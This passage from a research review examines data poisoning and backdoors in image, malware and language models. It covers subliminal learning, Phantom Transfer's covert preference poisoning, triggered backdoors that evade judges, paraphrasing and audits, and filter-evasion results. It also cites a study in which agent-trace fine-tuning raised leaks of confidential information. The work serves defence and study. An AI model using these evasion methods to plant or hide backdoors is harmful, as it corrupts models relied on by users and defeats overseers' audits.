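*TraceGuard* requires no known poison. It screens collections of image-text pairs, and its premise is that a small amount of poison can redirect a model only if the poisoned samples reinforce one another. An attacker may have to repeat a phrase, for example, or pair many pictures of one thing with text about another. Pretrained encoders convert the images and texts into lists of numbers, from which the method calculates six features:

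- whether samples with similar images have similar texts
- whether samples with similar texts have similar images
- whether moving from a sample to its image neighbours and then to their text neighbours leads to the same samples as the reverse order
- how much less similar a sample is to its neighbours in one medium than in the other
- how common its most frequent phrase is in the dataset
- how much better its text fits the texts of similar images after deleting one phrase.

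The method combines these into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each sample in the top 10%. To decide how many samples to treat as suspicious, it takes the top share p of one ranking and calculates the contrast c, the average count inside that group minus the average outside. It then picks the p that maximises p(c − 2). If c is 4 for the top 5%, 3.2 for the top 10% and 2.3 for the top 20%, then p(c − 2) is 0.10, 0.12 and 0.06, so it picks 10%. It may then replace this group with a better one, such as all the samples that share a phrase common among the suspicious samples but rare elsewhere.

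The researchers checked the premise by weakening five attacks without changing the share of poisoned samples. The stronger the attack, the further the features of poisoned samples were from those of clean ones. But no single feature was enough. At a false alarm rate of 5%, phrase frequency detected all the poisoned samples from one attack, while the best feature for another detected only 28%.

Across 19 attacks, *TraceGuard* removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean samples. After retraining, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 cases, though one attack had hardly worked even before filtering. In a test on five attacks, averaging the six feature ranks left success rates of 24% to 100%, while the full method left at most 3.2% after removing the same number of samples. These figures come from one training run each, but they suggest that a plain average can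 dilute a strong signal from one detector with weak signals from the others.

A high detection rate did not always stop an attack. Against the ToxicTextCLIP attack, the method found 91% of the poison, yet the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing only the detected poison left the attack with a 79% success rate, while removing all the poison left it with 1.6%.

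The method has other weaknesses too:

- Attackers who knew how it worked and used two alternative phrasings cut its detection rate on one backdoor from 100% to 13%, and the attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Against another attack, evasion reduced detection to 1%, but the disguised attack itself succeeded only 8% of the time, down from 87%.
- For one attack, it missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5%.
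- It removed 5% to 10% of datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of a clean dataset compiled from several sources. The selection rule has no option to remove nothing, because it falls back on the smallest share in its list when no group stands out.

### Votes among separately trained models

A defender can also limit how much any one sample can affect the result, without finding the poisoned samples. Deep Partition Aggregation (2020) divides the training data into k parts that share no samples, usually assigning each sample by its hash, a fixed code calculated from the sample. It trains a separate model on each part and takes a majority vote of their predictions. An added sample goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote.

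If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, each poisoned sample can at most move one vote from the first to the second, which narrows the lead by two. The result can't change as long as the number of poisoned samples r satisfies:

2r < n₁ − n₂

With five models and two classes:

| Vote | Lead | Poisoned samples it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 0 |

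The guarantee holds for any poison, however well formed, because it depends only on counting votes. But it requires that each part's data affect only that part's model. An attacker who alters an existing sample may also change its hash and move it to another part, which can affect two votes. The guarantee is only that poison didn't change the answer, which may have been wrong anyway.

The drawback is that each model is trained on little data. To withstand 500 poisoned samples among 50,000 images, the winning class needs a lead of at least 1,001 votes. That requires at least 1,001 models, each trained on about 50 images.

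*Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) measured the practical effect with up to 33 models, after flipping 2% to 11% of the labels in two small datasets. The next table gives the average share of spam each arrangement recognised on the first dataset, where the researchers used their knowledge of which labels they had flipped.

| Arrangement | Spam recognised |
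|---|---|
| One model, trained with the poison | 80.4% |
| Ensemble, poison spread evenly among the models | 81.6% |
| Ensemble, poison confined to one model | 84.5% |
| One model, poison removed | 87.4% |

Confining the poison works better than spreading it because only one vote is lost, but removing it works best. However, a real defender doesn't know which labels are wrong. Assigning samples by hash raised recognition by 1.4 percentage points over the single model. Bena and colleagues' own method, which estimates each sample's risk from its distance to the class boundary, its neighbours and the class centres, raised it by at most 2.0 points. But they set the risk thresholds separately for each attack, which a defender facing an unknown attack could not do.

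On the second dataset, which describes molecules and has only 1,525 training samples, the single poisoned model recognised 79.3% of the target class. The ensembles recognised 72.2% even when the researchers knew where all the poison was, so splitting the data did more harm than leaving the poison in.

The formal guarantee does not cover any of these results. Two per cent of the spam data is about 54 labels, and a unanimous vote of 33 models is guaranteed to withstand changes to only 16.

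### Valid program files as poison

Companies that train malware classifiers often take their labels from antivirus engines, or from services such as VirusTotal that combine many engines' verdicts. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that an attacker can corrupt these labels. Antivirus engines rely heavily on short byte patterns, while trained classifiers learn from broader properties of a file. A tiny change to a file can therefore reverse its antivirus label and leave the classifier's features almost the same. The poisoned samples are well-structured program files with ordinary features, and their wrong labels come from a source the defender trusts.

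The experiments used about 241,000 Windows programs, 13 antivirus engines and eight victim models that represent files in six different ways. The attacker's targets were 30 malicious programs to be classified as harmless and 30 harmless ones to be classified as malicious. With 100 poisoned files per target, the models misclassified 92% of the targets on average, and their F1 score on clean test files barely changed. The poisoning rate of 0.06% given in the abstract is for each target. The experiment attacked all 60 targets at once, so poisoned files made up 3.7% of the training data.

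Yang and colleagues then tried six defences. The sphere and slab filter measures distance from the class centres, much like two of the filters that Koh and colleagues defeated. Beatrix and SCAn check a model's internal features for statistical irregularities, and loss-based filtering uses the training loss. These four defences and a fifth, spectral signatures, each removed the most suspicious 5% of every class. The sixth, Deep Partition Aggregation, split the training data into five parts. The averages below are calculated from the results for the eight models and differ by up to two points from those printed in the paper.

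| Defence | Attack success, labels from 13 engines | Attack success, labels from Microsoft Defender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 98% |
| Spectral signatures | 87% | 94% |
| Sphere and slab filter | 85% | 92% |
| Beatrix | 85% | 90% |
| Loss-based filtering | 83% | 90% |
| SCAn | 85% | 94% |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 87% | 90% |

The five filters could have removed all the poison, since their 5% removal limit exceeded the 3.7% poison rate. They failed because they ranked too many clean files as more suspicious than the poisoned ones. A hundred similar files with the same wrong label are probably hard for such filters to distinguish from an ordinary part of the class.

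The result for Deep Partition Aggregation is weaker evidence. With five models, the method can guarantee a prediction against at most two poisoned samples, and a hash would have put about 20 of each target's 100 poisoned files in every part of the training data, so there was no reason to expect protection. Guaranteeing one prediction against 100 poisoned files would take at least 201 models, each trained on about 840 files, which might be practical. Against the full attack, with 6,000 poisoned files, it would take more than 12,000 models, each trained on about 14 files.

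Poisoned files are easier to notice as a group, because each target needs many near-copies. Yang and colleagues recommend finding very similar files and limiting their number or weight in training. They didn't test this defense, but their other results suggest the limit would have to be strict, since five files per target were enough for a 56% success rate.

The study's test on VirusTotal itself supports the claim that an attacker can get harmless programs labelled as malware, but not that an attacker can get malware labelled as harmless. Thirty altered harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 26, well above the ten or so at which dataset builders commonly label a file malicious. Thirty altered malicious programs fell from 52 detections to 29, still above that threshold. The study also assumes that the victim collects the attacker's files.

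### What provenance records can establish

A provenance record lists where a sample came from, who supplied it and when. If it includes a cryptographic hash, it can also be used to check whether the sample has changed since. This check would detect the change if an attacker bought an expired domain and replaced the images that a dataset links to, but websites also change their images for innocent reasons.

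Records also let a defender group samples by contributor and combine evidence that is too weak to detect in any single sample. Once a sample is confirmed as poisoned, the defender can use the records to find others from the same source, which could then serve as SAGE's known poisons. An attacker can make both uses less effective by submitting samples through many accounts.

Even an accurate record of a sample's origin does not show that the sample is harmless or its label correct. In the malware study, such a record would correctly list a member of the public as the file's submitter and the antivirus engines as the source of its label. Yang and colleagues advise dataset builders to separate public submissions from trusted collections and to treat antivirus verdicts as one signal among several. Files on which the engines disagree, or whose labels change abruptly, should go through further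 checks, such as being run in isolation. Yang and colleagues did not measure how much of the attack would survive these precautions and leave that to future work.

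## Poisoned fine-tuning data for language models

The poisoned program files in the malware study looked ordinary but had wrong labels, whereas poisoned text for a language model may contain no error. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller collection of examples, usually prompts paired with good answers. Most prompts have many good answers, so an attacker can choose among them without writing anything false or strange.

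Free text also calls for different detectors. A GRU or autoencoder trained from scratch has to learn the language from the defender's own samples, which may be too few to teach it much about meaning. Recent studies use large pretrained models instead:

- A language-model judge reads each sample, together with instructions on what to look for, and decides whether to keep it. It needs no labelled poison, and the defender can describe a suspected attack to it in plain English.
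- An embedding model turns each sample into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The defender can then apply outlier methods to those numbers.
- A paraphrasing model rewrites every answer. It doesn't look for poison, but the rewriting may remove the wording that carries it.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that contains no reference to it. In the basic experiment, a "teacher" model instructed to love cats continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

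The number lists contain no visible sign of the teacher's preference for a judge to find. The usual explanation for the transfer is that the preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and a student that starts from the same weights moves towards that preference as it learns to imitate those picks. The same numbers don't have that effect on a student with a different base model. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o, the transfer almost disappeared.

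The effect is fragile even when the base models match, so an attacker who doesn't control the training method and system prompt can't rely on it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied students trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. The transfer was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training. Without a system prompt it named them in 13%, close to the original model's 9%.

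### How Phantom Transfer works

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) adapted the idea to ordinary instruction data and made it work between different base models. The researchers told a teacher model, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, to favour a target and had it give very brief answers to the 52,000 everyday prompts in Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset. They then removed the answers that mentioned the target or visibly favoured it. The remaining answers looked like data for teaching a model to be concise. One, for example, describes an API as "A software intermediary."

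The four targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. The students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. After training, the researchers asked each student 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite religion". The attack success rate is the share of answers that named the target.

Averaged over the 16 pairs of student and target, students named the target 51% of the time when trained on data written by Gemma-3 and 37% when trained on data written by GPT-4.1. The paper gives 51% as the average of all 32 runs, but its tables give 44%. Students trained on clean, concise answers named the target less than 1% of the time. Results for single pairs ranged from 0% to 96%. GPT-4.1's pro-Stalin data was almost useless, perhaps because its safety training made it resist the role.

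After fine-tuning on Gemma-3's data, GPT-4.1 named Reagan 84% of the time, so the teacher and student don't need the same starting weights for the poison to work. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations from their training text, and that faint patterns of wording can evoke the same target in all of them. Open-ended prompts, which give a teacher more freedom in its wording, produced much stronger poison than prompts with few reasonable answers. This result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

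### What the defences removed

Draganov and colleagues tested two versions each, uninformed and informed, of a word-frequency filter and a judge. The filter removes samples containing words that are far more common in the suspect data than in a reference set. The reference set is ordinary Alpaca answers in the uninformed version and clean answers in the same concise style in the informed one. The uninformed judge, GPT-5.1-mini, first reads up to 1,000 samples to look for suspicious themes. The informed judge gets a description of the attack, the target and the kinds of hint to look for.

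Neither the word-frequency filters nor the judges found more than 6% of the poisoned samples. The word-frequency filters flagged 4% to 5% of them, but the uninformed filter also flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset, so it did little better than deleting samples at random. The uninformed judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned samples but 7.8% of the clean dataset. The informed judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned samples, depending on the target.

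The next table gives the attack success rate for GPT-4.1 Mini after each defence, using data written by Gemma-3.

| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | UK | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 66% | 46% | 65% |
| Random removal of 10% | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Word frequency | 84% | 72% | 36% | 59% |
| Word frequency, informed | 84% | 68% | 34% | 57% |
| Judge | 62% | 74% | 34% | 47% |
| Judge, informed | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
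| Paraphrasing | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Isolation forest | 68% | 50% | 32% | 76% |
| Classifier trained on poison | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

Each figure comes from one training run and about 50 questions, so a true rate of 50% could easily come out as 40% or 60%. Most of the differences in the table are no larger than that.

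Paraphrasing had the clearest effect, lowering the average across all four students from 51% to 36%, compared with 48% for the informed judge. But the rewritten answers still carried the preference, possibly because three-word answers leave little to rewrite. In one sample, the paraphraser removed a British expression by changing "Bin liners" to "Trash bags", but only changed "Charlotte Bronte" to "By Charlotte Bronte". In another 2026 study, Gisler, He and Qiu found that subliminal learning also survives faithful paraphrasing.

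Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest (which flags points that a few random splits can isolate) all ran on sentence embeddings in this test. In earlier uses, the first three took their features from a model trained on the suspect data. Sentence embeddings reflect what an answer means, and these answers have ordinary meanings, so the test provides little evidence about the original versions.

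The classifier, a Gemma-3 model with four billion parameters, had the greatest advantage because the researchers trained it on labelled samples of clean data and of all four kinds of poison. Its accuracy over the five classes was about 30% according to the main text and 40% according to the appendix, while guessing would give 20%. It was best at recognising the Stalin data, and the Stalin attack was the only one it stopped.

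### Removing harmful steps from agents' records

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) describes a related problem in data for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of agents at work, some of which included harmful steps such as slowing down another program. In a test scenario unrelated to those tasks, the model's rate of leaking confidential information rose from 4.6% to 24.9%. The rate was still 24.6% when another model deleted every harmful step from the records before fine-tuning.

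Dixit concludes that the harmful intent behind the records spreads through all their steps. The controls only partly support this. Records written as harmless from the start raised the rate to 15.5%, which accounts for more than half of the increase. Much of the effect therefore comes from something other than harmful intent. The leaking test also used only one scenario prompt.

### How far the Phantom Transfer result reaches

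Most of the datasets in *Phantom Transfer* contained only poisoned samples. Outlier methods rely on a clean majority, which these datasets lacked, and filtering couldn't lower the poisoned share. For example, a filter that removes 80% of poisoned samples and 5% of clean ones would reduce 10,000 poisoned samples to 2,000, but the dataset would still be entirely poisoned. In a mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 8,000 clean samples, the same filter would leave 400 poisoned and 7,600 clean, cutting the poisoned share from 20% to 5%.

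The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned samples in the training data. In tests with Gemma-3 as the student, 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A good filter might therefore weaken the attack in mixed data even if it missed many poisoned samples. The attack success rates in the table can't rule that out. The detection rates are stronger evidence against it, because a filter that flags about 4% of both poisoned and clean samples leaves the poisoned share unchanged in any mixture.

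The informed judge's detection rate is low partly because the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to discard samples with any detectable sentiment when they made the poison. The judge was therefore tested only on samples that the model had already missed. A real attacker could filter samples the same way, but a different or stronger judge might have found more.

The same kinds of defence worked on more overt attacks. The two uninformed filters, word frequency and the judge, caught every sample with an inserted trigger word, with false alarm rates of 0% and 6% respectively. An informed judge faced two attacks that hide answers to multiple-choice questions, one in the choice of phrase and the other in the choice of flower name. For each attack, it caught all 1,035 samples and flagged none of the 1,035 ordinary questions mixed in with them.

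The attack's effect also varied unpredictably between targets. In a test with 30 public figures as targets, a Gemma-3 model with 27 billion parameters named Neil Armstrong 54 percentage points more often after training. For 19 of the 30, the increase was less than ten points. Training all the weights removed subliminal learning, but it is unclear whether it would also stop this attack, because all the open-weight students used LoRA and OpenAI doesn't publish how it fine-tunes its models.

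### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

The poisoned share probably matters more when the attack uses no trigger, which would explain the apparent conflict with the study in which 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size. Clean answers compete directly with poisoned answers to similar prompts when there is no trigger. If the attack does use a trigger, the clean data rarely contain it and so don't teach the model to ignore it.

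Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can even help the attacker. They fine-tuned a student model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 number lists from a teacher model that had been told to answer only in German. Every prompt contained the name Michael. Trained on these lists alone, the student never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists without that name, it answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on only the poisoned lists had no effect, and using twenty times as many of them produced German in at most 4% of answers.

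A simplified version of their explanation uses two weights, where a is how strongly the student links German to the number task and b is how strongly it links German to the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so the student can fit these examples with any weights that satisfy a + b = 1. Suppose training favours small weights and the name is harder to use than the task, so that training minimises a² + 9b². This gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. Clean examples contain the task without German, which pushes a towards 0 and therefore b towards 1. Only b matters in a conversation that mentions Michael but has nothing to do with numbers, so adding clean examples makes the link to German ten times as strong there.

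The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. When a small classifier of handwritten digits was trained on 500 mislabelled images with a white patch, it classified 10% of patched test digits from other classes as sevens. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images without the patch raised this to 60%. A defender who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could therefore see no effect and approve it. Mixing in trusted data isn't a safe remedy either, at least when the poison has a trigger.

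### What follows for recurrent and autoencoder ensembles

*Phantom Transfer* did not test recurrent networks or autoencoders as defences, alone or combined, so it gives no detection rate for such an ensemble. A GRU trained from scratch would probably do no better than the classifier's 30% to 40%, even with the same labelled examples of the exact poison, because the classifier had learned far more about language.

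An autoencoder would train without labels. If it trained on the suspect data, it would learn to reconstruct the poisoned answers just as well as the others. If it trained on clean answers, it would still have to flag an answer like "Madrid." when it came from a biased teacher, even though the clean teacher would often have given the same answer. Combining the autoencoder with a recurrent network couldn't overcome this, because the total variation limit applies to any detector that classifies one sample at a time.

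This remains an inference, because a better detector might find differences that the classifier missed.

### Evidence from the whole dataset and from training

Small differences add up over many samples. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, used this to identify the target of a poisoned dataset:

1. Turn each answer into an embedding.
2. Subtract the embedding of a clean model's answer to the same prompt.
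3. Average the differences over the whole dataset.
4. List the 20 terms whose embeddings lie closest to that average, from a vocabulary of several hundred topics.

When the clean answers came from an unbiased copy of the teacher, the list included a term related to the true target for 97% of the datasets, and one related to a given wrong target for 7%. With clean answers from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%. The Matthews correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, were 0.83 and 0.46. Many mistakes were between similar targets, such as Reagan and Stalin.

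A defender can use the method to learn what a dataset promotes, but not which samples to remove. Jürß and Liò tested only fully poisoned datasets, and rare poison would shift the average far less. Their false positives are wrong guesses about biased datasets, so they don't measure how often the method would flag a clean one.

Influence estimation can rank individual samples by their effect on the model. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena et al., 2026) compared three such methods on number lists that carried animal preferences, testing three animals on each of three models. The best method, EK-FAC, compares gradients, adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each weight. In a Qwen model, the 30% of samples it ranked highest transmitted the whole preference for dogs. But for three of the nine model-animal combinations, its rankings were no better than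 chance.

Ranking single tokens worked better than ranking whole samples, probably because the signal sits in a few tokens scattered over many samples, and scoring a whole sample dilutes it. A defender would need to know which preference to look for, since the method starts from examples of the unwanted answer.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, avoid detection altogether. They assume that the data come from several known sources, and that more sources teach the useful skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour. They fine-tune a separate model on each source, have the models jointly write new answers to all the prompts, and train a fresh student on those. In the simplest version, the score of each possible next word is the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1:

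| Next word | Model A | Model B | Lowest | Rescaled | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| panda | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| dog | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| cat | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Model A's preference for pandas mostly disappears because model B doesn't share it, while a plain average would keep half the difference. Narang and colleagues report that the method suppressed hidden animal preferences and unsafe medical advice while keeping the skills the sources shared. Unlike Deep Partition Aggregation, it allows for a source in which every sample is poisoned. It fails if the attacker supplies enough of the sources, or if several vendors unknowingly use data from the same biased teacher.

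### Auditing the trained model

A defender who can't clean the data can still examine the model trained on it. Draganov and colleagues audited their pro-Reagan models in three ways. First, they used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model interviews the suspect model and another scores the conversation. Second, they asked the model directly about its loyalties, its favourite thing and what it should or shouldn't mention. Third, in a prefill audit, they started the model's answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and let the model finish it. GPT-5 judged whether something seemed wrong in the second and third audits.

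Petri rated the four poisoned models' need for attention at 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10, compared with 6.4 for an unpoisoned Gemma-3. Direct questioning did much better. It raised an alarm in every trial on the poisoned models and in 30% of trials on the unpoisoned one. But GPT-5 mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of its explanations, and never for two of the models, so the actual problem often remained unidentified after an alarm.

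The researchers also trained models to favour Catholicism only when a prompt alluded to Reagan. Half of that training data was clean, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped the attack. Direct questioning now raised alarms in 20% of trials for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 80% for Gemma-3 and none for OLMo-2, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to mention it, and without it the model mostly behaves normally.

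An ordinary test of ability might have raised suspicion. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma-3's clean answers and 29% on average after training on its poisoned ones. With data from GPT-4.1, the score fell much less, from 70% to about 61%. But a defender would rarely have the clean version for comparison, and training a model to be brief may lower its score even without poisoning.

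Access to the model's internals might make the trigger less important. Draganov and colleagues recommend comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, but their audits used only the model's answers.
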